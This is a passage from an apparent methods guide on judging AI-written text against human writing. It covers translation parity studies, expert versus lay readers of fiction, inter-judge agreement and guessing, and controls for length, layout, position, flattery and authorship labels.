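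When the judges saw one translation at a time, the human translations averaged 75.5 and came fifth, 4.9 points behind the leader, Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the judges saw three at once, the human translations averaged 81.3 and came third, 1.9 points behind. The averages have no margins of error, so the change in rank could partly be chance. Showing three at once also cut the time per passage from 78 to 54 seconds and reduced the average disagreement between judges from 20 to 17 points. Appearing beside a stronger translation lowered a translation's score by only about half a point. If evaluators need to know both which text is better and whether it is good, rating the two side by side looks like the best compromise.

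### One sentence or the whole article

The translation experiment at the start of this section was a reply to Microsoft researchers' claim that their system had reached human parity. In *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (2018), Hassan and colleagues defined parity as no statistically significant difference between the scores of human and machine translations. Bilingual crowd workers saw a source sentence and one translation, and used a slider from 0 to 100 to rate how accurately the translation conveyed the meaning. Each source of translations received at least 1,827 judgements. Microsoft's best system averaged 69.0 and a newly commissioned human translation 68.5, which was not a significant difference.

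They commissioned the new translation because the existing reference contained errors (it scored only 62.1), and they repeated the evaluation on different sets of sentences. But the workers never saw the articles that the sentences came from.

Läubli and colleagues re-evaluated the same human and machine translations with different judges, a different response format and different context. They hired professional translators with at least three years' experience to choose the better translation or declare a tie. Four translators saw the Chinese source and judged which version expressed its meaning more adequately. Four others saw only the English and judged which text was better English. Both groups compared single sentences and whole articles, which averaged about eight sentences.

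| Question and context | Machine preferred | Tie | Human preferred | Machine's win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meaning, sentences | 103 | 19 | 86 | 54.1% |
| Meaning, articles | 74 | 22 | 104 | 42.5% |
| Better English, sentences | 66 | 36 | 106 | 40.4% |
| Better English, articles | 44 | 57 | 99 | 36.3% |

The first row fits Microsoft's result. Even professionals who compared the translations directly showed no significant preference when they judged the meaning of single sentences, so changing the judges and format was probably not enough to overturn the claim. When the same professionals saw whole articles, they significantly preferred the human translation.

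One article, about an app, shows how this can happen. The human translator consistently called the app "WeChat Move the Car", while the machine called it "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move". Some of these names might be acceptable in isolation, but a reader of the whole article would think there were three apps. The machine translated each sentence separately, so it could only have kept the name consistent by luck.

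The result also varied with the question. On single sentences, the machine's win rate was 54.1 per cent for meaning and 40.4 per cent for English, a bigger gap than the one between sentences and articles. This surprised Läubli and colleagues, because fluency was supposed to be the strength of this kind of system. They suggest that the judges of meaning, most of whom were native Chinese speakers, may have been more lenient towards literal translations. With only four judges per question, it is hard to separate the effect of the question from the effect of the judges.

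Translation evaluation has since moved towards longer texts, and AI systems have improved enough to change the result. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports on the 2025 round of the field's main annual competition, which used whole documents as sources and had professionals judge the translations. Human translations reached the leading group in only 6 of 15 language pairs. According to *REBEAL* (2026), the human reference ranked first in five of six language pairs in the 2022 and 2023 rounds, but this pattern no longer held in 2024.

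These results come from comparisons with particular human translations, some of them poor. Judges found at least one error in 18.6 to 86.7 per cent of the human reference's segments, depending on which of the language pairs in *REBEAL* they were judging. The judges also miss errors. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026), a more thorough procedure found many more errors, and the competition's own annotations covered only 21 per cent of them.

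People still seem to be ahead in fiction. In *AI translation of literary texts is 'fine'* (2026), 15 keen readers compared published translations of recent novels with AI versions. They preferred the human translation in 19 of 30 comparisons (63 per cent) of excerpts of about 8,000 words, and in 522 of 772 comparisons (68 per cent) of shorter passages. Longer context did not increase the human lead, although 30 comparisons are too few to rule out such an effect.

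A sensible default is to show judges as much as a real reader would see, which for a news article is the whole article. If evaluators can only afford to use extracts, they can also have judges compare a sample of complete texts and check whether the win rate changes.

### Saying what "better" means

If the question is only "Which is better?", one judge may look for mistakes and another for good sentences. The translators in Läubli and colleagues' study had a stated criterion and still agreed only modestly, with Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) between 0.13 and 0.32. The researchers attributed this partly to the high quality of the machine translations and partly to their own instructions, which did not explain how serious different errors were.

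Narrower questions can make judges agree more. The judges who compared freelancers' news summaries with a model's agreed more about which summary contained more facts than about which was better overall. The factual question gave them something to look for. Explaining the scale can help too. When Zouhar and colleagues described what each range of scores meant and added a tutorial, the average disagreement between judges fell from 15.9 to 13.4 points.

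Splitting quality into parts doesn't guarantee agreement, though. In *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (Singh, Eyasir and colleagues, 2026), three people rated 100 AI-written stories from 1 to 5 on five qualities. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.23 for craft and only 0.04 for originality. Judges given a label like "originality" still have to decide mostly for themselves what counts.

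In a separate set of 30 pairs, Singh and colleagues asked which story followed the instructions better and which was better overall. A model judge gave the same answer as the human judge, including ties, in 63.3 per cent of pairs on instructions and 40 per cent on overall quality. If they had asked only the overall question, they would have missed that the model judge was more useful for judging how well a story followed instructions than for judging its overall quality.

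Whether to ask separately depends on what the text is for:

- **Accuracy** needs its own question when a mistake could cost the reader something, as in medical advice or a legal summary. Judges also need the source material, or they will be rating how accurate the text sounds.
- **Usefulness** needs one when the reader has a task to do. An accurate answer may be too long or too technical to help.
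- **Style** needs one when evaluators want to know whether good prose is winning comparisons despite weak content, or the reverse.

People read short stories mostly for pleasure, so asking judges only which story they would rather read may be enough.

Evaluators who ask about several qualities should still ask for an overall preference. Averaging the separate answers gives each quality equal weight, but few readers think a pleasant tone makes up for a wrong date. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky recommend letting the judge decide how much each quality matters. The separate answers then help explain the overall choice.

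The two notices about the water supply show how to repair a poor question. "Which notice is better written and more informative?" asks two things at once, and a judge who thinks that B is more gracious and A more informative has no honest answer. It also doesn't say who the notice is for. A better version gives the judge the manager's request and a situation: "You live in this building and find this notice on your door." It then asks:

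1. Which notice includes more of the information in the request, without mistakes?
2. Which would help you more in planning your Tuesday?
3. Leaving the information aside, which has the better tone and wording?
4. Overall, which would you rather receive?

Judges answer each question with A, B or "no real difference", and the instructions explain when to choose the last option. The judge who slightly preferred A might answer A, A, B and A. The manager would know to keep the hours from A and perhaps add the apology from B.

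## Choosing the judges and measuring their reliability

Two groups of judges can compare the same texts and have opposite preferences. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon compared text from AI models with text by trained fiction writers. Judges who were also trained writers preferred the AI text in about 27 per cent of comparisons, while general readers preferred it in about 57 per cent.

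### The same excerpts, two groups of readers

The task was to write up to 450 words in the style of a well-known author, such as Han Kang or Salman Rushdie. The prompt contained 20 sample passages, a description of the author's style and a summary of what the excerpt should cover. For each of 50 authors, three of the 28 trained writers wrote an excerpt. Nearly all the writers had taken or were taking a master's degree in creative writing.

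GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote some of the AI excerpts from the same prompt as the writers. For the rest, the researchers fine-tuned (further trained) a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. They then had GPT-4o correct grammar and inconsistencies in the fine-tuned models' excerpts, so readers' judgments of those excerpts also reflect a little editing.

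The 28 writers also served as judges, though never of their own work. The other judges were 516 college-educated people from Britain and the United States, recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Both groups were blinded and had to choose a winner. They judged writing quality and, in a separate task, which excerpt was closer to the author's style. Each pair went to three trained writers and to 19 or 21 general readers, for a total of 10,920 judgements. These are the results for writing quality:

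| AI text | Judges | Odds ratio (95% interval) | AI win rate | Agreement (kappa) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompted | Trained writers | 0.13 (0.06–0.28) | 27% | 0.41 |
| Prompted | General readers | 1.82 (1.53–2.15) | 57% | 0.08 |
| Fine-tuned | Trained writers | 1.87 (1.16–3.02) | 58% | 0.67 |
| Fine-tuned | General readers | 5.42 (4.41–6.66) | 70% | 0.12 |

Fine-tuning shifted the trained writers' preference to the AI text, but only narrowly, at 58 per cent (interval 52 to 64). It also strengthened the general readers' existing preference.

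The two groups disagreed about the prompted models too. General readers chose GPT-4o's excerpts 62 per cent of the time, Claude's 60 per cent and Gemini's 50 per cent. The trained writers chose Claude's excerpts 43 per cent of the time, which is not clearly below 50 per cent, but chose the other two models' excerpts only 19 per cent of the time. A developer deciding between GPT-4o and Claude would therefore choose differently depending on which group judged the excerpts.

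### How to read the odds ratios

The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A text that wins 75 per cent of the time has odds of 0.75 / 0.25, or 3. An odds ratio divides one set of odds by another, and a value of 1 means the two are equal.

In this study, the odds ratio is the AI excerpt's odds of winning divided by the human excerpt's odds. One wins exactly when the other loses, so if the AI's win rate is *w*, the human's odds are the AI's odds turned upside down:

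odds ratio = [*w* / (1 − *w*)] ÷ [(1 − *w*) / *w*] = [*w* / (1 − *w*)]²

To recover the win rate, take the square root first:

*w* = √OR / (1 + √OR)

For the general readers and the fine-tuned models, √5.42 is 2.33, and 2.33 / 3.33 is 70 per cent. Treating 5.42 as ordinary odds would wrongly give 5.42 / 6.42, or 84 per cent. The paper describes the trained writers' 0.13 as roughly an eight-fold preference for human text, but these writers chose the human excerpt less than three times as often as the AI one. For the prompted models, the conversion is approximate because the odds ratio averages over three models.

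Majority voting can also make a preference look stronger. It counts a two-to-one vote as a complete win, which usually moves the result away from 50 per cent. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, a companion paper on the same experiment, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) decided each pair by a majority vote of three expert judges. The human text won 82.7 per cent of pairs, compared with 73 per cent of individual judgements.

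The companion paper used a smaller panel of 131 lay judges and found no significant difference between experts and lay judges after fine-tuning. With 516 general readers, the difference was clear. The smaller panel made too few judgements to detect it, so the companion paper's result does not show that the two groups agreed.

### Experts or the intended readers?

Experts can notice things that other readers miss. Chakrabarty and Dhillon examined the reasons judges gave for their choices and found that lay judges mostly praised text that flowed well or was easy to follow. One lay judge complained about unbearably long sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, a novelist known for writing long sentences. Experts wrote longer explanations, said more about the narrator's voice and the characters' inner lives, and more often quoted the lines that had persuaded them.

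Lay judges who rewarded flow were following the instructions, which told everyone to consider coherence, "how well ideas flow together", along with fluency and effectiveness. One of the trained writers also admitted later to "looking primarily for just readability".

Experts can also share a taste that other people don't. Here the judges had written the human excerpts themselves, and most had taken similar courses, so they may have favoured the qualities those courses teach. This can't fully explain their preferences, because the same judges later preferred the fine-tuned AI's writing.

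A publisher who wants to know what will sell should therefore ask people who buy that kind of book. College-educated Prolific users are a rough substitute, since many may never choose to read Han Kang. Keen fiction readers would be closer to those buyers. Those who compared AI and human translations of recent novels preferred the human versions about two thirds of the time.

The right judge depends on the claim and on whether readers can assess what matters to them. Readers can tell whether a thriller is boring, and an expert's approval matters little if they think it is. But a patient may find a medical leaflet clear without knowing that the dose is wrong, so patients should judge its clarity and a pharmacist should judge its accuracy.

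When both groups are relevant, evaluators should report each group's preferences separately. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon found that readers preferred the AI's writing for 28 of the 30 authors, but general readers supplied 63 of the 72 judgements for each author, so the result mostly reflects general readers' taste.

Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, found a similar divide among 101 readers in five older datasets. They measured 17 features of each story, such as sentence length and changes of mood, and worked out which best predicted each reader's preferences. The readers fell into two groups, one mostly lay and the other mostly expert, although the sorting used no information about expertise. Lay readers gave more weight to readability and sentence structure, and experts to themes, rhythm and emotional variation.

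Business students favoured AI text in 57.6 per cent of comparisons, while two panels of critics and writers favoured it in 13.1 and 2.2 per cent. The gap probably exaggerates the effect of expertise, because the panels read different texts. The students compared a small language model with average writers, while the critics compared GPT-4 and similar models with an established novelist or with stories from *The New Yorker*. The experiment with author imitations is better evidence, since both of its groups judged the same pairs.

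### Newer comparisons

The models in that experiment are all from 2024, so its win rates are out of date. Newer models probably do better with prompts alone. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), readers preferred GPT-5's stories to GPT-4o's in 60.0 or 62.9 per cent of votes, depending on how much reasoning GPT-5 did. That comparison doesn't show how either model would do against human writers.

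General readers still seem to like AI fiction. In *Study finds readers rate AI-written stories higher*, Mehrotra (2026) reports that they often rated AI stories above human ones until they learned who had written them. The *New York Times* quiz with the *Blood Meridian* excerpt drew more than 86,000 people in March 2026, and 54 per cent preferred the AI text overall. But SmarterX's *The New York Times Pitted AI Against Legendary Authors* notes that the quiz had only five pairs of short passages. With so many readers, the result is very precise for those five pairs but much less informative about AI writing in general.

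In *Skill Training with Corruption and Reconstruction Loop* (2026), five readers who work with scripts preferred the human script to the best AI version in 47 of 75 comparisons. They preferred the AI version in 21 and judged 7 to be ties, so the AI's win rate was 32.7 per cent, counting each tie as half a win. A professional screenwriter sometimes preferred the AI script to the human original, while other practitioners complained that the AI scripts sounded "too literary".

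### How careless judging imitates parity

A judge who picks at random chooses the model half the time, whatever the texts are like. Suppose that a share *g* of all judgements are guesses and that attentive judges prefer the model with probability *w*. The win rate that evaluators observe is then

observed win rate = (1 − *g*)*w* + *g*/2

If the true win rate is 80 per cent and half the judgements are random guesses, the observed rate is 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 50, or 65 per cent.

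| Share of guesses | True win rate 80% | True win rate 20% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 80% | 20% |
| 20% | 74% | 26% |
| 50% | 65% | 35% |
| All | 50% | 50% |

Guessing moves the preference rates of both good and bad models toward 50 per cent, shrinking the margin in proportion to the share of guesses. A company could therefore make a weak model appear to match human writing by hiring inattentive judges.

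Guessing can't push a win rate past 50 per cent, however, so random carelessness can't account for the split between trained writers and general readers. If the general readers had shared the trained writers' taste but paid less attention, they would have chosen the prompted AI text between 27 and 50 per cent of the time. They chose it 57 per cent of the time, with an interval of about 55 to 60. A shortcut such as always picking the simpler text could explain the difference, because it favours one source.

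### What agreement between judges measures

Raw agreement is how often two judges choose the same text. In a forced choice between two texts, two judges who picked by tossing a coin would agree half the time, so 50 per cent agreement is no better than chance.

Say that each judge takes the majority side of a pair with probability *q*, independently of the others. Two judges agree if both take the majority side or both take the minority side:

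agreement = *q*² + (1 − *q*)²

If two judges agree 70 per cent of the time, each chooses the text that most judges would prefer in about 82 per cent of comparisons. A majority vote among three such judges would choose that text about 91 per cent of the time. These figures assume that every pair of texts is equally difficult to judge. In practice, judges may nearly always agree on some pairs and split evenly on others.

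Chance-corrected measures, such as kappa, show how much of the possible improvement over chance the judges achieved:

kappa = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

With 70 per cent agreement and 50 per cent expected by chance, kappa is (0.7 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.4. Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two judges, and Fleiss' kappa, which appears in the table of results above, is used for more than two.

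Chance agreement rises when one side wins most comparisons. If judges each choose the model's text 90 per cent of the time, two of them would agree on 0.9² + 0.1², or 82 per cent, of pairs even if their choices had nothing to do with the texts. Raw agreement of 85 per cent would then give a kappa of only 0.17, so both numbers are worth reporting.

The same formula converts the kappas in the author study into rough rates of agreement. If the researchers classified each choice as "AI" or "human", a kappa of 0.67 implies that two trained writers agreed on about 84 per cent of the fine-tuned pairs. For general readers, a kappa of 0.12 implies about 63 per cent agreement, compared with 58 per cent expected by chance.

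The low kappa doesn't make the general readers' 70 per cent win rate unreliable. If every reader had a 70 per cent chance of preferring the AI text in every pair, kappa would be zero, but the win rate across 1,890 judgements would still be close to 70 per cent. The low kappa means that readers hardly agreed on which AI excerpts were better than the human excerpts paired with them. A large panel can therefore measure the overall preference well, but a single general reader is a poor guide to any one pair.

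Agreement also can't separate guesses from differences of taste. Judges who agree 70 per cent of the time may all be attentive and simply like different things. Or they may have identical tastes and be guessing about 37 per cent of the time. Showing the same pairs again helps to tell these cases apart, as three imaginary large panels illustrate:

| Panel | Model's win rate | Agreement between judges | Same choice when a pair returns |
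| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone guesses | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Half always prefer the model, half always the human | 50% | About 50% | 100% |
| Everyone agrees, and the model wins half the pairs | 50% | 100% | 100% |

A panel can prefer the model's text 50 per cent of the time for different reasons. The judges may be choosing at random, in which case the result doesn't measure preference. Each judge may consistently prefer one source, with half favouring the model and half the human writers. Or the judges may agree with each other, preferring the model on some prompts and the human writers on others. The freelancers who judged news summaries each had a steady preference for one source, so they were probably closest to the second case.

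### Screening crowd workers

A good record on a crowdsourcing site doesn't guarantee careful work. Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2023), in *A Needle in a Haystack*, recruited 200 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, to rate summaries. Every worker had completed more than 1,000 tasks, with at least 99 per cent approved, but 62 failed an attention check, a highlighted instruction to ignore the task and select particular answers.

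Removing those workers raised average agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, from 0.25 to 0.41. If workers like them guessed throughout a pairwise evaluation, 31 per cent of the judgements would be random, and a true win rate of 80 per cent would appear as 71 per cent.

Only 26 workers passed the full qualification test with at most one mistake, and 12 of those finished a longer task that took about an hour. Finding each of the 12 cost about $43. One of the 12 submitted most answers in less time than it normally takes to read the article. Excluding that person raised alpha from 0.40 to 0.45.

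The selected workers agreed with one another better than three researchers did on the same task, but they matched expert judgements less well than Zhang, Mille and colleagues had hoped. Judges can agree closely and still apply the wrong standard, and model judges can show the same problem. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?*, a model judge scored GPT-5's story above GPT-4o's in all 40 pairs, but human readers preferred GPT-5's about 61 per cent of the time.

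### Practical checks on judges

Qualification tasks should test skills that have right answers, such as spotting an invented fact in a summary, and not whether a judge shares the evaluators' preferences. Suppose six of ten judges always prefer the model's text and four always prefer the human's. The win rate is 60 per cent, but if the evaluators drop the four for disagreeing with the majority, it rises to 100 per cent and the remaining judges agree perfectly.

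To catch judges who aren't reading, researchers can include pairs in which one text is known to be better. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) tested model judges this way, pairing intact stories with three kinds of bad alternative: the story's words in random order, its first sentence alone, and a story written for a different prompt. The same pairs could be used to check human judges.

The results also give an estimate of guessing. An attentive judge always picks the intact story and a guesser picks it half the time, so

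share correct = 1 − *g*/2

If judges get 90 per cent of these pairs right, *g* is 20 per cent. An observed win rate of 62 per cent would then correspond to a true rate of (0.62 − 0.10) / 0.80, or 65 per cent. This is probably a minimum correction, because judges who notice scrambled words may still guess between two long, competent essays. It is safer to publish the uncorrected figure too.

Showing a judge the same pair twice tests their consistency on the texts being studied. The second showing should come much later, with the two texts swapped on the screen. If a judge guesses 20 per cent of the time and otherwise has firm preferences, the two answers will match in 0.8² + (1 − 0.8²)/2, or 82 per cent, of cases. A lower figure may reflect more guessing, but attentive judges also change their minds when two texts are nearly equal.

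Evaluators can also include pairs of human texts. If the labels are assigned at random, judges should choose each label about half the time, so a clear departure from an even split suggests a fault in the procedure. If judges agree well on these pairs but not on pairs of human and AI texts, inattention probably doesn't explain the disagreement. The author study had three human excerpts for each of 50 authors, enough for 150 such pairs without any new writing.

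Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon used other checks. They asked readers to explain each choice in two or three sentences, and flagged those whose reasons were generic, off topic or inconsistent with their choice. They also excluded people who used AI to write their reasons or spent less than 30 seconds on a comparison. The 30-second minimum was lenient, since reading even two 200-word excerpts in that time would require a speed of 800 words a minute. Requiring written reasons probably did more to discourage guessing.

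Evaluators should set the rules for excluding judges before they see any win rates, and report the result with and without the excluded judges. Otherwise they can too easily find fault with judges whose answers they dislike.

### Harsh and lenient judges

When judges score texts separately, some are harsher than others, so a system whose texts go to harsh judges will get a lower average than it deserves. Statisticians in educational testing correct for this with rater models. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, applied one to ratings of news summaries from OpenAI's 2020 summarisation project.

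In their model, the chance of a summary getting one score rather than the score just below it depends on four quantities:

log odds of the higher score = quality of the summary − difficulty of the criterion − severity of the judge − height of the step

The "step" allows for judges who use a scale differently, for example by avoiding its ends. Among the 15 judges, some were consistently lenient and others severe, and one stood out for keeping to the middle.

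The T5 model had the highest raw average score among the AI systems. After the scores were adjusted for the judges, two models trained on human feedback ranked above both T5 and the human reference summaries. This adjustment can therefore change whether a system ranks above or below the human baseline.

The new ranking is tentative, and Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call the work a proof of concept. They fitted the model separately for each system because they could not estimate a version that included all the systems. The separate estimates may not share a common scale, which makes comparisons between the systems less secure.

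Pairwise comparison avoids much of this problem. A harsh judge is harsh to both texts, so the severity cancels out when the judge picks the better one. A judge's preference for one *source* does not cancel, and a model of pairwise choices needs a term for it:

log odds that a judge prefers the model = average preference + that judge's own leaning

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon planned an analysis with a separate term for each reader, but the calculations didn't work reliably. They used a simpler model instead and adjusted its margins of error because each reader had judged several pairs.

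Any such correction requires judges to assess some of the same texts. If one person judges only the stories and another only the business letters, a difference in their results could come from either the judges or the kinds of text. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish suggest three to five judges per text, with enough shared texts to link all the judges. Even without a statistical model, evaluators can publish the win rate from each judge's choices, which would at least show whether the panel was split into two opposing groups.

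## Preventing length, layout, order and authorship from deciding the result

Even attentive judges can choose a text because it is longer, has neater headings, appears on the left or seems to come from a person. Evaluators can control for each of these, but most controls also remove something that readers reasonably care about.

### When a 60 per cent win rate falls to 52

Suppose a model and a pool of human writers answer 500 requests for advice, and judges prefer the model's answer 300 times. The model usually writes more, so the evaluators group the pairs by whether the two answers are similar in length, meaning that the longer one has at most 10 per cent more words.

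| Pairs | Number | Model's wins | Model's win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model's answer longer | 240 | 168 | 70% |
| Similar length | 200 | 104 | 52% |
| Human answer longer | 60 | 28 | 47% |
| All | 500 | 300 | 60% |

The 8 points above 52 per cent may reflect a real advantage of the longer answers, such as a warning or an example that the shorter ones leave out. If so, evaluators who ignore those pairs discard evidence of that advantage. If the extra words are padding that judges mistook for effort, 52 per cent is the true result.

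The 200 similar pairs may also be unusual. Since the model tends to write long answers, the human answers that match it in length probably come from people who put in more effort than most. A win rate of 52 per cent could mean that the model is about as good as the hardest-working writers and better than the rest. Or these pairs may come mostly from simple requests that anyone can answer well in three sentences, so judges see little difference between the two answers.

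The 60 per cent is how often people prefer the model's answers as written, and the 52 per cent is how often they prefer them when the lengths happen to match. To find out whether the extra length was useful, the evaluators could ask an editor to cut repetition from both answers in each pair without removing information, then show the edited pairs to new judges. If the model still won about 70 per cent of the pairs in which it had originally written more, padding would not explain its lead.

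### Matching lengths and adjusting for them

Evaluators can avoid much of the bias from length by giving the model and the human writers the same word range. They should then check the lengths of the finished texts, because models sometimes miss the target, as GPT-3 did with its news summaries.

A word limit changes the task, though. If a model rambles without one, a 150-word limit hides a fault that its users would see. A limit can also put a writer who needs more space at a disadvantage, so the allowed range of lengths should come from the real task, such as what a newsletter would print.

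Another method is to generate texts freely and discard those of the wrong length. Anand and colleagues did this when they compared human writing with AI continuations of the same opening passages. They kept a continuation only if its length in characters was within 20 per cent of the human one. That suited a comparison of styles, but in a preference evaluation it could favour the model. If the model's longest texts are also its worst, discarding them removes bad writing from the model's sample but not from the human one.

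Cutting finished texts is even riskier, because it can remove the ending, as may have happened to the human stories compared with GPT-3's.

Regression adjustment keeps every pair and leaves the texts alone. For each comparison, evaluators record who won and how long the two texts were, then fit a logistic regression:

log odds that the model wins = *a* + *b* × ln(model's words / human's words)

When the texts are equally long, the logarithm of their length ratio is 0, so the log odds of the model's text winning are *a*. If the fit gives *a* = 0.08 and *b* = 0.8, the predicted win rate at equal length is 1 / (1 + e^−0.08), or 52 per cent. If the model's text has 50 per cent more words, the log odds are 0.08 + 0.8 × 0.405, or 0.40, and the predicted win rate is 60 per cent. With twice as many words, it is 65 per cent. OpenAI's researchers used this kind of adjustment on their summaries of Reddit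 posts in 2020.

The regression can't separate the effect of padding from the effect of content. If longer answers also contain more useful advice, *b* includes the effect of that advice, and setting the ratio to 1 removes it along with the effect of padding. The prediction can also depend on very few pairs. If the model nearly always writes twice as much as people do, hardly any pairs are close to equal in length, and the 52 per cent is an extrapolation.

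Adjusting for more variables doesn't necessarily help, because controlling for length, clarity, detail and warmth would remove most of the reasons anyone has for preferring one text to another. It is better to choose one or two adjustments before seeing the results and to publish the unadjusted win rate beside the adjusted one.

### Layout and polish

Headings and bullet points help readers find things, but they can also make thin content look organised. Small errors have the opposite effect. The 2024 paper *Detecting the corruption of online questionnaires by artificial intelligence* reports how people rated the quality of ten pairs of texts, each with one human and one AI version. Ratings did not differ for six pairs, favoured the AI text in three and favoured the human text in one. In the three pairs where the AI text was rated higher, the human text was informal, with noticeable typos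 and incomplete sentences.

To measure the effect of layout, evaluators can show one group of judges the pairs with their original formatting and another group the same pairs as plain text in a single font. If the model wins 58 per cent of comparisons with formatting and 53 per cent without it, formatting accounts for 5 points of its win rate. Whether those points should count depends on the text. Numbered steps make a recipe easier to follow, while headings in a personal essay are mostly decoration. GDPval includes slides and spreadsheets, for which layout is part of the task.

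Stripping the formatting can also damage a text. Short fragments make sense as a list but read badly as a paragraph, and judges would blame the writer for a problem the evaluators caused. It is safer to tell both sides to write plain paragraphs, or to give both the same template.

Typos need a similar decision. If the claim is about storytelling, an editor can correct the spelling in every text. If it is about finished work, typos belong in the comparison, provided the human writers had a spellchecker and enough time to use it.

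### Left, right and the order of pairs

Tossing a coin to decide which text goes on the left cancels judges' preference for one side of the screen only on average. If judges pick the left-hand text in 60 per cent of evenly matched pairs, and chance puts the model's text on the left in 58 of 100 pairs, a model at parity would be expected to win 51.6 per cent of them (0.58 × 60 + 0.42 × 40). Placing the model's text on the left in exactly half of each judge's pairs, in random order, removes the extra 1.6 points.

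Evaluators can also calculate the model's win rate separately for texts shown on the left and on the right. If the model wins 62 per cent of comparisons on the left and 50 per cent on the right, its balanced win rate is 56 per cent and position moves the result 6 points either way.

Balancing the order leaves the texts unchanged, so of the controls in this section it is the least likely to remove anything valuable. But it does not recover the differences that careless judges miss. When the order is balanced, a judge who always picks the left-hand text pulls the win rate towards 50 per cent, just as a guesser does. A large difference in how often judges pick each side is therefore a reason to check whether they are reading both texts.

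The order of the pairs can also affect the result. Someone who reads 100 pairs in a row may learn to recognise the model's writing by the twentieth and judge the rest by an opinion they have already formed. Giving each judge fewer pairs reduces this risk, and comparing early judgements with late ones shows whether this happened.

### Flattery, confidence and substance

Praise can make readers prefer a text without making it more useful. Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE* reports the largest recent measurement of this effect. People in Britain and the United States talked to two unnamed AI models about whatever mattered to them and chose the better one. By June 2026, 23,707 people had cast more than 50,000 votes with a clear winner, covering 51 models.

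Another AI model scored the conversations for qualities such as length, flattery and "substance", meaning how well the response achieved the person's goal. Prolific then estimated how each quality changed a response's odds of winning, before and after adjusting for the overall strength of the two models. The last column converts the adjusted odds ratio into a win rate for an otherwise even contest.

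| Advantage of one standard deviation in | Odds ratio, unadjusted | Odds ratio, adjusted | Win rate from an even start |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Substance | 1.49 | 1.28 | 56.1% |
| Flattery | 1.33 | 1.12 | 52.8% |
| Length | 0.94 | 0.96 | 49.0% |

(An odds ratio of 1.12 gives 1.12 / 2.12, or 52.8 per cent. These ratios need no square root, unlike those in the study of author imitations.)

Flattery therefore helped a little, and length did not help. Prolific also found that wins by a more effective response that was neither longer nor more flattering were 2.49 times as common as wins by a less effective response that was longer or more flattering.

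Prolific sells studies of this kind, so it benefits commercially from the conclusion that ordinary people's judgements are worth collecting. Nobody outside the company can rescore the conversations, because it doesn't release them. The scores for substance come from an AI model and may not match how effective the person who asked found the answer.

The more flattering models in these contests seem to have been stronger on average, because the unadjusted flattery effect is larger than the adjusted one. If flattering models were weak, they would lose more often, and the unadjusted effect would be the smaller of the two. One of Prolific's explanations, that most of the unadjusted effect comes from weak models that happen to flatter, therefore also seems to be backwards.

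Independent work supports the result on length better than the broader claim that substance beats style. *Too Good to Be Real?* took AI answers to questions from online forums and rewrote the passages that explained too much. For DeepSeek, one of the models, this made answers 29 per cent shorter on average. Against real users' answers, the rewritten answers won 67.4 per cent of comparisons and the unedited ones won 60.4 per cent. The margins of error overlap, so the rewriting may not have helped, but there is no sign that judges preferred the extra explanation.

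On the forums themselves, real answers with more votes tended to have more emotional appeal and more memorable phrasing than other answers to the same question, while explicit reasoning had a weak negative association with votes. Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno's 2025 study of fiction readers likewise found that lay readers gave particular weight to readability and sentence structure.

Prolific's own data show a similar pattern. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, received top marks for helpfulness and completeness but finished in the bottom half on preference. Prolific counts being engaging as part of quality. If it were counted as style instead, style would appear to play a much larger role than the figure of 2.49 implies.

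These results come from comparisons between AI models, in conversations where the models were flattering the judge. Judges who compare a model's essay with a human one usually read text addressed to someone else, so praise may affect them less. Surface differences could still matter a great deal when the two texts are close in quality. Prolific found that as models became closer in substance, the share of comparisons decided on surface qualities rose from 6.6 per cent towards 9 per cent.

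A simple control for flattery is to tell both writers to leave out greetings and compliments. But this would remove part of what makes a condolence letter or comments on a pupil's homework good. Asking judges to disregard tone probably won't work well either. When Prolific asked for separate ratings of task performance, style, flow and trust as well as an overall judgement, a single general impression explained 65 per cent of the variation in the answers.

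In Prolific's data, responses that hedged appropriately were slightly less likely to win (odds ratio 0.91), so comparisons also need to control for confidence. Giving judges the source material and a separate question about accuracy lets them penalise false certainty. Editing every text to sound equally sure would hide that fault, which can mislead readers.

### How an author label changes the ratings

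Readers often think less of a story if they believe AI wrote it. *People Hate Stories They Think Were Written by AI* (University of Florida, 2024) describes research in which people gave poor ratings to stories labelled as AI-written, even when a person had written them.

In *Bot or not* (*Judgment and Decision Making*, 2026), Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg separated the effect of the authorship label from that of the text. Some participants read a story written by a person and others read one by ChatGPT. Within each group, half were told that a person had written their story and half that ChatGPT had. All participants then rated the story's quality and how absorbing it was.

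The published study had 1,682 participants, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI-Generated Stories Beat Human-Written Ones on Quality Ratings, Study Finds*, but the abstract of an earlier draft gives 1,498. Each participant read one of six stories, three by human authors and three by ChatGPT on similar themes.

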